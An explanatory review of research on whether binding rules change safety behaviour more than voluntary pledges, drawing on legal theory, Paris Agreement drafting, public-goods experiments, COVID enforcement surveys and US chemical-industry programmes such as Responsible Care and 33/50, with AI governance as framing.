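# Whether binding rules change safety behaviour more than voluntary commitments, in other industries and among AI companies

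## What makes a commitment binding, and how its effect is measured

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no authority can enforce as such. A binding rule is a duty that a court, a regulator or an arbitrator can enforce, however it is worded. Soft law falls between the two and consists of codes, declarations and guidelines that set out what governments expect without creating an enforceable duty.

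Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now subject to both voluntary commitments and binding rules. Since 2023 they have signed pledges to governments, accords and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a few statutes, including California's SB 53, now apply to them. It is unclear how much moving from voluntary commitments to statutes changes what these companies do. Older industries have made the same move, and researchers have had longer to study them.

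*The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) reviewed management research on pollution and similar harms. It concluded that mandatory rules typically improve firms' environmental performance a good deal, while voluntary programmes on their own are unlikely to. For treaties, *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes the studies comparing binding with non-binding obligations as mostly equivocal. The findings may differ because "binding" covers several things, which tend to occur together in national law but separately in agreements between states.

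### Wording, legal force, monitoring and penalty

If a rule says that a factory must test its boilers every year, the "must" is wording. The rule has legal force if a legislature or an agency with the power to do so issued it, because the factory then has a legal duty to comply. There is monitoring if an inspector checks the test records, and a penalty if the inspector can fine the factory for having none. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a trade association with no legal authority can print "must" in a leaflet, and a parliament can create a legal duty but hire no inspectors to check compliance.

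The usual scholarly scheme for taking such arrangements apart comes from international relations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, distinguished three properties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actors it addresses, so that others can judge their conduct by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and perhaps to make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and each can vary independently, though the article also sorts examples into high and low:

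| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original competition rules of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna ozone convention (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the environmental programme of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
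| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The two ozone agreements had the same legal force, but the Montreal Protocol, which came two years later, was more detailed. The European competition rules were vague on paper, but courts and the European Commission spent decades filling them in, and Abbott and colleagues regard such arrangements as nearly as "hard" as fully precise ones. They do not treat harder arrangements as better, and cite an argument by two of their group, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, that softer ones may suit parties with diverse interests.

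In the terms of the boiler example, obligation is legal force, precision is part of wording, and delegation covers much of the monitoring. The scheme has no separate category for penalties. It deliberately drops the idea that law needs a coercive sovereign behind it. That makes sense for treaties but less for companies, which do have such a sovereign over them. The scheme also leaves compliance out of the definition, as should any study of whether binding rules work, because if "binding" already meant "obeyed", nobody could find out whether binding rules are obeyed more.

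Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, distinguishes legal force from enforcement. A norm created through a recognised law-making process is law even if no court can apply it and no sanction follows a breach. This sense of "binding" is wider than a duty some authority can enforce. Sanctions can also exist without a legal breach, as under a US statute that provides for trade sanctions against countries that "diminish the effectiveness" of an international conservation programme. Bodansky also observes that legal form, courts and enforcement often go together within a country but much less often between countries. Studies of national regulation measure the combined effect of all three, while studies of treaties often measure the effect of legal form with little support from courts or enforcement. The stronger results for national regulation may therefore come more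 from inspectors and fines than from legal status, although companies and states differ in so many other ways that this comparison proves little by itself.

### "Must" without law, and one verb in Paris

Many AI governance requirements are worded as mandatory but are not legally binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) coded 382 provisions from 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. The jurisdictions include the European Union but not the United States or China, where developers build most of the leading models. The paper found 94 "must" requirements, most of them outside binding law. Only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law.

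Some of that gap is a matter of timing, because Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted but not passed bills that would put mandatory duties on AI providers. Japan has no hard law on general-purpose AI, yet its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI consists of requirements. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure comes through bidding and procurement. That is one person's account, but the researchers saw something similar in finance. They classed 15 of 21 provisions in financial-sector guidance as enforceable soft law, because the body giving the advice already supervises the firms receiving it.

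Counting the "musts" in these texts would lead a reader to badly overestimate how much enforceable law they contain, because many provisions specify no monitoring or no penalty. Of 127 prohibitions in the collection, 56 percent do not indicate who would notice a breach. Among the absolute bans, which have the sternest language, 27 of 39 (69 percent) name no means of detection. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Schwab and colleagues coded texts and did not observe conduct, so their figures cannot show which of these provisions anyone follows.

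The choice of verb did matter in the Paris climate agreement of 2015. On the last day of the talks, the French hosts released what they presented as the final draft. Under Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. Lederman (2015) explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* that "shall" would have created an obligation under international law. The US delegation apparently believed that such an obligation needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or of majorities in both houses of Congress, and it had no prospect of getting either. Secretary of State John Kerry recalled saying, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." He pointed out that every earlier text had used different wording.

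The hosts were reluctant to reopen a take-it-or-leave-it text because other countries wanted changes of their own. Rajamani (2016), who worked on the UN drafting team at the talks, recounts in *The 2015 Paris Agreement* that there was "furious huddling" in the room before the secretariat declared the "shall" a typographical error. According to the Third World Network's bulletin *Paris Update No. 17* (2015), an official read out the change as a "technical correction", and some developing countries disliked the manoeuvre.

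So whether the United States could join depended on one word. That word mattered only because the document was a treaty. The Copenhagen Accord, the political deal that governments struck in 2009, also contains the word "shall", but Bodansky notes that it creates no legal obligation there. The episode also shows that insisting on legal force can drive away the party whose conduct matters most, or lead that party to promise less.

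It is much less clear that "shall" would have changed any country's emissions. Rajamani reads the sentence as urging developed countries to continue with the kind of targets they had already accepted under an earlier agreement and pledged again before Paris. On that reading, they could have complied with a binding version without changing what they were doing.

### When it pays a company to comply

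A simple decision rule puts the components together. A company complies when the cost of complying is lower than what it expects to lose by refusing:

*C < pF + R + qL*

Here *C* is the cost of compliance, *p* the chance that an authority detects and punishes a breach, and *F* the fine. *R* is the expected loss of reputation. *L* is what a new regulation would cost the company, and *q* is how much its refusal raises the chance of that regulation. The three terms on the right correspond to pressures that Aragón-Correa and colleagues found in the research on pollution: sanctions, lost legitimacy, and the expectation of stricter rules.

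Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with a statute costs a company $5 million and that refusing carries a 20 percent chance of a $1 million fine. Although the statute is legally binding, its expected penalty is only $200,000, or 4 percent of the cost of compliance. Reputation and the fear of regulation would have to supply the other $4.8 million of incentive, compared with the full $5 million under a voluntary pledge with the same content. More inspectors would not make the penalty sufficient, since even certain detection would raise the expected penalty only to $1 million. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $25 million to be enough by itself.

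Monitoring also raises the reputational term, because customers and journalists cannot punish a breach they do not know about. A law with a trivial fine can therefore still matter if it forces companies to disclose what they do. Legal status may raise the term too. Rajamani lists greater reputational damage among the effects that scholars ascribe to binding agreements between states, and it seems reasonable to expect that a company's reputation would likewise suffer more if it had "broken the law" than if it had "fallen short of its pledge". The formula does not show how large this difference is.

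The rule also assumes that companies calculate, but they often don't, or do so only for some decisions. Bodansky borrows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's idea of an "internal point of view", the sense among people subject to a rule that compliance is required. A firm whose lawyers treat statutory duties as beyond discussion will obey a law even if it carries no fine, and *pF* doesn't capture this effect of legal force. The Japanese companies that treat a guideline as something they must obey would show that the same attitude can apply to soft law.

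### Voluntary action under threat of law

Economists have studied the last term of the formula, the prospect that a law will follow if voluntary action fails. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who can make a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. They followed it with a journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). They showed that with a single firm there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off, and that how much pollution the firm cuts depends on how likely the legislation is.

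A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A law would force the firm to cut 100 tonnes at $100,000 a tonne, or $10 million in all. Under an agreement, the firm can choose its own methods, which lowers the cost to $80,000 a tonne. If talks fail, there is a 30 percent chance of the law, so the firm's expected cost is $3 million. It will accept any agreement that costs less than that, which means a cut of up to 37.5 tonnes. The regulator can expect a cut of 30 tonnes if talks fail (30 percent of 100), so any figure between 30 and 37.5 tonnes suits both. If the chance of the law rises to 60 percent, the range moves up to between 60 and 75 tonnes.

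In the full model, a large enough threat makes it possible to reach the level of abatement that is best for society, but Segerson and Miceli stress that this outcome is not guaranteed. This is easy to see in the small version, because the threat sets only the range of possible outcomes and bargaining determines where the parties end up within it.

Suppose they settle on a cut of 35 tonnes when the chance of the law is 30 percent. The agreement gains 5 tonnes compared with a world in which talks failed and the threat of the law remained. The gain is 35 tonnes compared with a world in which nobody was considering a law and the firm had no reason to cut anything. The threat of a binding rule that may never be passed therefore accounts for 30 of the 35 tonnes. A study that counts this case as evidence that voluntary commitments work would report the cut correctly but miss its main cause.

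A voluntary agreement is less stable when several firms are involved, because cuts that prevent regulation benefit every firm, and each would like the others to pay for them. In the earlier example, suppose the new regulation would cost the company $40 million. If its refusal raises the chance of regulation by 12 percentage points, joining avoids an expected cost of $4.8 million, exactly the amount that was missing. If the company is one of many and its refusal adds only one point, joining avoids only $400,000, and the company stays out. Segerson and Miceli found that this kind of free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry facing an emissions tax if it missed a collective target, and found that a sub-group of firms still had reason to take part.

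*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) gives a less flattering account. Governments may turn to voluntary programmes, offering participants modest technical help and good publicity, when political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case, the programme is a sign that the threat of legislation is weak. A pledge can look the same under either account, so assessing one requires finding out how likely a law was when the companies signed, and whether their effort fell once the law became less likely.

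### Compliance and additional effect

Compliance is conduct that matches a rule or promise. The additional effect of a rule or promise is the change in conduct that would not have happened without it. Compliance is much easier to observe, and it can be complete even when there is no additional effect, as might have been the case if Article 4.4 had been binding.

In another invented example, 40 of an industry's 100 equal-sized plants join a pledge to reduce emissions, and they cut them by 30 percent over the next few years. The 60 plants that stay out cut theirs by 25 percent over the same period, perhaps because fuel prices rise or because a law applies to every plant. The pledge therefore accounts for at most 5 percentage points of its members' reduction, or 2 points across the industry.

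Even the 5-point difference may not be due to the pledge. Companies choose whether to join, and those with good records or cheap improvements available have the most to gain and the least to lose by joining. Joiners therefore already differ from the rest, which is called the selection effect. If the 40 plants were already cutting emissions 6 points faster than the others before the pledge existed, they should have finished 6 points ahead without it. Since they finished only 5 points ahead, the comparison would then give no evidence that the pledge reduced emissions.

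Selection can also make a voluntary scheme look less effective in a raw comparison than it is, if poor performers join to avoid scrutiny. Aragón-Correa and colleagues list this adverse selection among the reasons voluntary programmes disappoint. The comparison also goes wrong if the pledge changes the plants outside it, for example by leading them to copy the joiners' methods. Part of the outsiders' 25 percent is then due to the pledge, and subtracting all of it understates the pledge's effect.

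Binding rules avoid the most obvious form of the problem, since companies cannot decline to be covered, but their effect is still hard to measure. Legislatures often write into law what most firms already do, and in those cases near-universal compliance is weak evidence that the law changed behaviour. Managers also act before a law takes effect. Aragón-Correa and colleagues report that firms adopt more ambitious environmental strategies when they sense stronger regulation coming, so a study that measures change from the day a law takes effect will include some of the law's effect in its baseline. A law also usually introduces wording, legal force, monitoring and penalties together, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed behaviour.

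Researchers would like a case in which only one of these varies. Lederman, asking whether the Paris correction would make any practical difference, quotes Bodansky's description of the ideal test, which would vary only the legal form and hold everything else constant. Nobody can do that with treaties, and Bodansky judged that two decades of effort had produced no definitive answers. It is easier in an experiment, where people can receive the same instruction as a request or an order, with or without a fine.

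## Experiments that vary only the wording or force of a rule

Economists usually run these experiments as public-goods games. Each player in a small group receives some tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and shares it equally, regardless of who contributed. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns most by giving nothing. Firms in an industry-wide agreement face the same free-riding problem. The experimenter can announce a rule about giving and vary the amount it requires, the penalty for breaking it or how it came about.

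### A stated minimum with unchanged incentives

In *Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (2007), Galbiati and Vertova put 108 students at the University of Siena into groups of six and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token a student put into a shared pot paid 0.3 tokens to every member of the group. The rules required no minimum contribution from a third of the students, at least 4 tokens from another third, and at least 16 from the rest, but all of them could still give any amount from 0 to 20.

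Enforcement was weak and worked the same way for everyone. Each student had a 1 in 12 chance of being checked. A checked student lost 1.2 tokens for every token they had given below the minimum, or gained 1.2 for every token above it. On average, the checks added 0.1 to the value of giving a token. A token in the pot returned 0.4 to the giver, while a token kept was worth 1, so a student who cared only about money should have given nothing under any of the three rules. Raising the minimum from 0 to 16 lowered a student's expected earnings by 1.6 tokens regardless of how much they gave, so it created no new financial reason to give.

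The students played once. They also stated what they expected the others to give, and how much they themselves would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The last column shows the average of those conditional answers.

| Required minimum | Average contribution | Expected from others | Average conditional contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
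| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

The high minimum raised giving by almost 7 tokens, about a third of what each student had. This was partly because students expected more from each other, and many people in these games are conditional cooperators, who give if they think others will. But the high minimum still added nearly 5 tokens in the last column, which holds the conduct of others fixed. Galbiati and Vertova conclude that the obligation changed both beliefs and the willingness to cooperate. Legal scholars call this the expressive effect of law, meaning that a rule influences conduct by stating what people ought to do, apart from any penalty.

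The minimum of 4 tokens was below what students gave anyway, and it made no significant difference to their actual contributions. Giving did not fall towards 4 either, which is some evidence against the worry that people will do no more than a weak legal standard requires.

Galbiati and Vertova varied the size of the required minimum but didn't test a recommendation, so suggesting 16 tokens might have worked as well as requiring them. The rules also differed in risk. A student with a minimum of 16 could avoid gambling on the check only by giving exactly 16, whereas a student with no minimum could avoid it by giving nothing. Galbiati and Vertova kept the incentives low partly to limit this problem, and checked their results against differences in students' attitudes to risk.

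A single decision also cannot show whether the effect lasts. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008), people played repeatedly. Higher minimums again led to higher contributions, but the obligation alone could not sustain cooperation and only affected how fast it declined. An unexpected increase in the minimum temporarily raised contributions, while a reduction did not change the downward trend.

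In later experiments, Galbiati and Vertova (2014) found that an obligation had a sizeable effect even without incentives. Adding incentives too weak to make giving profitable strongly sustained cooperation, so the two seemed to reinforce each other. Romaniuc, however, found in *What makes Law to change Behavior?* that small financial incentives had a lasting effect by themselves but only a temporary one when participants were also told what they should do. The first result favours pairing a clear duty with modest penalties, while the second suggests that the effect of the pairing can wear off. In both studies, a stated duty could raise contributions at first.

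### A fine too small to deter

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent*, tested what they call mild law, a rule whose penalty is too small to deter a selfish person. An earlier version of the study, *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), describes the design in detail. Students in groups of three each had 20 points to keep or put in a shared pot, and each point in the pot gave every member half a point. A student who put in all 20 points therefore ended up with 10 fewer than if they had put in nothing. The rule required all 20 and fined anyone who gave less. With the mild fine of 4 points, a selfish student still gained 6 points by breaking the rule, but with the severe fine of 14, they lost 4.

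The experimenter imposed the rules on 42 students, while another 60 voted in their groups on whether to adopt them. The table gives average contributions as a share of the maximum.

| Rule | Imposed | Adopted by vote | Rejected by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 30% | – | – |
| Mild fine | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe fine | 93% | 96% | 15% |

A fine large enough to deter worked almost perfectly, whoever had chosen it. A mild rule raised contributions by only 8 percentage points when it was imposed, which was not statistically significant. It raised them much more when a majority had voted for it.

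Students gave more when the mild rule passed, whether or not they had voted for it. Supporters gave 62 percent when it passed and 17 percent when it failed, and opponents gave 68 and 23 percent. The difference therefore does not seem to be simply a result of more cooperative students voting for the rule and then obeying it. Tyran and Feld explain it by what students learned about each other from the vote. Students expected the other two members of their group to give about a quarter of the maximum if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95 percent if both had.

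*Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games* (Gallier 2017) tested the same mild rule with 402 participants in Mannheim and reached a different conclusion. Participants first played ten rounds without a rule, and average giving fell from 10.24 to 3.78 tokens out of 20. Each group then voted on whether to adopt the rule. A computer randomly selected whether the vote counted and, if it didn't, whether the group saw the result and whether the rule applied anyway. Gallier could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and had the same information, but whose rule came from the vote in some groups and from the computer in others.

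In the next round, groups that had adopted the rule gave 8.21 tokens more than groups that had rejected it. Gallier attributes 7.12 of those tokens to the rule itself, based on groups that had the rule imposed on them and were not told how the vote went. The democratic choice accounted for about 1 token, which is not statistically significant. Over the ten remaining rounds, the imposed rule raised giving by an average of 7.48 tokens.

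An imposed rule with a trivial fine had almost no effect on giving in St. Gallen but raised it by more than a third of the maximum in Mannheim. The Mannheim participants had just watched cooperation collapse, which may have made them more willing to follow a rule. Both estimates rest on roughly 40 people in each condition, so neither is conclusive. They also don't isolate the effect of obligation, because the fine cut the cost of obeying from 10 points to 6, and some players who were nearly willing to give everything may have responded to the money.

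One of Gallier's findings concerns legitimacy. People who had voted against the rule gave an average of 14.71 tokens when the majority had enacted it, but only 2 when the computer imposed it and revealed that most of the group had wanted it. The 2-token average comes from only four people.

Markussen and Tyran (2023) review this research in *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* They list many experiments in which rules work better when people choose them, but also a considerable number that find no benefit or even harm. They conclude that the benefit has not been established as a general pattern. It may depend on culture, since in an experiment that Gallier describes, Chinese students and workers cooperated most when the rule was imposed.

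Mild penalties can also change how people police one another. The 2010 working paper *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* reports that legal sanctions partly replaced the sanctions players imposed on each other. Compliance still rose, and enforcement became cheaper. In an industry, customers and trade associations might likewise do less policing once a regulator takes over.

### Requests and orders outside the laboratory

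Lomotan and colleagues (2010) asked people working in health care how much obligation they read into the verbs of clinical guidelines. "Must" conveyed the most and "may" the least, with "should" in between. Readers of an AI company's safety framework would probably also see a change from "must" to "may" as a loosening. But the study did not measure whether doctors treat patients differently when a guideline says "must" rather than "should".

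Enforcement or payment can also reduce people's willingness to do something they would otherwise have done for their own reasons, an effect called crowding out. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, tested for this effect in a survey of 4,799 people in Germany during the first wave of the pandemic. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed to use a contact-tracing app, get vaccinated, limit their contacts, limit their travel and wear a mask. They rated each measure twice, once as a strong government recommendation and once as a requirement that the government would check.

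Respondents reacted most strongly to enforcement of the app. 36 percent fully agreed to use it if it was voluntary and 18 percent if it was compulsory, while the share who did not agree at all rose from 22 to 41 percent. Enforcement also lowered agreement for vaccination and contact limits. For masks and travel, negative and positive reactions to enforcement roughly cancelled out. Depending on the measure, between 25 and 40 percent of respondents reacted negatively to enforcement, and about half gave the same answer both times.

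Schmelz sets out three explanations from earlier research. Enforcement may suggest that the government distrusts its citizens, relieve people of the need to ask what a good citizen would do, or threaten their sense of autonomy. The first explanation fits the finding that people who trusted others more were more averse to enforcement, perhaps because they thought it unnecessary. But people who distrusted the government were also more averse, so a regulator's reputation may affect how much resentment its rules cause.

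Schmelz deliberately asked whether people agreed with a measure rather than whether they would obey an enforced law, so these answers do not predict disobedience. Someone who hates a compulsory app may still install it. The voluntary figure proved realistic, since downloads in the first six weeks came to about 37 percent of the phones that could run the app. The government never made the app compulsory during that period, so the compulsory figure cannot be checked in the same way.

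Attitudes to mask rules can differ from conduct. Schmelz found no average difference in willingness to wear a mask whether masks were voluntary or mandatory, yet compliance seems to have been better under a mandate. Betsch and colleagues (2020) compared voluntary and mandatory mask policies in Germany. *Face Masks During the COVID-19 Pandemic* summarises German research as showing better compliance with a mandate, which people also saw as fair and socially responsible. *Effectiveness and context dependency of social norm interventions* reports that mask wearing dropped sharply when Germany ended its long period of compulsory masks in March 2022, even though health officials still encouraged it.

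*Face masks considerably reduce COVID-19 cases in Germany* (Mitze, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020) compares German regions that introduced the mandate on different dates, and estimates that it had cut new infections by about 45 percent after 20 days. That is a large reduction, but it reflects the combined effect of a legal duty, a possible penalty and the expectation that everyone else in the shop will be wearing a mask. The drop in 2022 is harder to interpret, because people's fear of the virus may have changed along with the law.

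### From students and citizens to companies

None of these studies tested companies, and the laboratory games leave out much of what influences a company's decisions. In the decision rule *C < pF + R + qL*, anonymity removes the reputational term *R*, and the absence of later legislation removes *qL*. This helps isolate the effect of obligation, but the experiments therefore miss any extra damage that breaking a law does to a company's reputation.

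These experiments could also exaggerate the effect of obligation, because obeying cost so little. At Tyran and Feld's exchange rate of about 45 cents a point, a student who obeyed the mild rule gave up at most $2.70. A company that delays a product for safety testing may lose far more, perhaps to a rival that does not wait. A sense of duty strong enough to make a student give up $2.70 may not be enough to make a company accept that loss.

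Coordination is the mechanism most likely to carry over to companies. A company may be willing to spend more on safety if its competitors do the same, and a rule gives it a reason to expect that they will. Legal departments may even help, since they make a company's response to a clear duty more predictable than a student's. But the expectation has to hold up against what competitors actually do. Cooperation in the repeated games faded when only an obligation supported it, and companies often cannot see what their rivals do in private. Monitoring would therefore matter even if the fines were negligible, because it would reassure companies willing to comply that their competitors are complying too.

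A precise voluntary standard might coordinate companies too. Galbiati and Vertova's results don't show whether the word "required" or the number 16 produced the effect. If it was the number, a pledge to run a specified test before every release could achieve much of what a law with the same content would, at least until a signatory withdrew. A vague law might achieve less than either the pledge or the precise law.

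The expressive effect is harder to transfer to companies. Managers and engineers can feel bound by a rule, but their company's decision may also pass through lawyers who ask what the text requires and what a breach would cost. The effect could be stronger than it was among the students in firms that routinely obey statutes, but it could disappear in firms that decide whether to comply by calculating the cost of a breach. These experiments cannot show which response is more common, because their "law" was an instruction from an experimenter. Tyran and Feld also used neutral language, calling the fine a "deduction" and the pot a "group account", which probably weakened any sense that breaking the rule was wrong.

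Resentment probably works differently in a company. A corporation has no sense of autonomy, but its founders and staff do, and they can respond to an unwelcome rule by lobbying or suing. The more plausible danger is that a safety team starts checking whether a product satisfies the rule instead of whether it is safe. That could reduce the team's work beyond the legal minimum, although the students with a minimum of 4 tokens showed no such decline.

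Enforcement can also reassure those who already comply. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* includes the argument that governments may need mandates to keep the trust of the vaccinated majority. Companies that already pay for safety have a commercial reason to want a binding rule, since it would impose similar costs on their competitors.

The voting experiments may be a poor guide to codes that companies help to write, because support for a rule is a useful signal only if it is hard to fake. Gallier points out that a selfish player can vote for a mild rule in the hope that the others will take the vote as a promise, and then give nothing. A company can endorse a code for the same reason. Markussen and Tyran do cite a study in which voting raised cooperation much more in groups of two or four than in groups of ten, so voting might work better in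 an industry with only a few leading firms.

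## Pollution pledges by US chemical companies

Since 1987, US law has required manufacturing plants to report their releases of more than two hundred toxic chemicals. The duty covers plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants must report even if their owners haven't joined a voluntary scheme, so researchers can compare companies that made a pledge with companies that didn't. Most voluntary schemes don't allow this comparison, because they collect data only from members, if at all.

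The inventory is a binding rule, although it only requires companies to disclose their pollution, not to limit it. Publicity alone can push a company to act. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* reports that firms featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters immediately approached the EPA and promised to improve. Every company in the studies of the inventory faced this pressure as well as ordinary pollution law. The studies therefore measure what a pledge adds to binding rules and cannot show what it would achieve in an industry without them.

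### Responsible Care

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member has to adopt.

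The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emission levels. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

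King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. The study compared members with the rest of the industry. Because the inventory covers both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They calculated how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and line of business.

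They also modelled which firms joined. Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, as might be expected of firms with more to lose from the industry's bad name. Members also polluted more than other firms in the same lines of business, so membership did not skew towards companies that were already doing what they promised.

After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members of similar size, visibility and initial pollution. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox added fixed effects, which control for lasting differences between firms. But that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

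King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the scheme began, identifying future participants by their membership of the trade association. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows the percentage-point rise in each group's annual rate of improvement after 1990.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | 11.9 | 1.1 |
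| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | 19.3 | 10.7 |

The gap between the groups is statistically significant in every row. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions even though non-members sped up their reductions more.

That doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned outside attention towards non-members, in which case it caused part of their progress. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. The "before" period is only the first few years of a new reporting system.

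Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used what economists call instruments, which here are factors that made a plant's owner more likely to join Responsible Care without directly affecting pollution at that plant. One instrument was conditions at the owner's other plants. If local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, membership then costs Dow less as a whole. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to belong to a member, even without local pressure there. Another instrument was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the program existed.

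Without this correction, members' plants emitted about 20 percent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than comparable plants. The correction shrank the gap to between 3 and 5 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the original gap therefore seems to be due to the kind of company that joined. At the favourable end of the margin of error, membership would have cut pollution per employee by only 2 percent.

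The final version of the study, published in 2013 with a larger sample of 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9 percent, during a period when the average plant was cutting pollution by 4 percent a year. The estimate is fragile, since it moved from roughly zero to 16 percent between versions. The instrument may also bias the estimate, because a company that has to spend heavily in New Jersey may have less left to spend in Louisiana, which would look like a harmful effect of membership. But neither version found that members cut pollution faster than non-members, nor did King and Lenox.

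The evidence also gives little support to Dawson and Segerson's model, in which some firms still have reason to act while others free-ride. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a statistically significant reduction in pollution at only about 1 percent of members' plants.

Responsible Care seems to have done much better at preventing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Matching members' plants with similar non-members' plants instead gave an estimate of 0.66. The estimates differ more than fourfold, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

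Companies may have more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting routine emissions, which could explain the contrast. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant, and news of it damages the whole industry, while routine emissions mainly harm the neighbours. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one firm's accident did to other chemical firms rose after a major crisis and fell once the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. If this conjecture is right, the scheme worked where members already had good reasons to comply.

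### Adding outside auditors

In 2005 the association made certification by an outside auditor compulsory for members. This comes close to isolating the effect of stronger monitoring, because the scheme remained voluntary. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants owned by members and non-members between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents.

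The vagueness of the codes may explain the result for emissions. An auditor could confirm that a company had a programme for reducing waste, but could not fail it for missing an emission level, because the codes set none. Certification also gave no one the power to fine a company.

King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would achieve more, although they expected it to need sanctions too. King's later account of the research, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), lists impartial evaluation as a feature of effective schemes, but it also lists coercion by campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

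The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, relied on private inspectors to monitor its members and on the federal nuclear regulator to penalise them. King and Lenox report that the institute twice disclosed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the penalties may not be the only reason for its better reputation.

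### The 33/50 programme

The EPA launched its first voluntary programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The agency wrote first to the 600 companies with the largest releases and then to about 7,500 others. Roughly 1,300 joined, and they accounted for more than 60 percent of the 1988 total.

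Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, report that the programme did not penalise companies for refusing to join or for dropping out, and did not require them to set numerical targets. Participants received certificates and favourable mentions in EPA reports. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early.

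In an early evaluation, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) studied the chemical industry and found that participation significantly reduced toxic releases between 1991 and 1993, after correcting for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, put the reduction at about 28 percent. Khanna and Damon also found that participation lowered companies' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, which suggests that participants were spending money on more than publicity.

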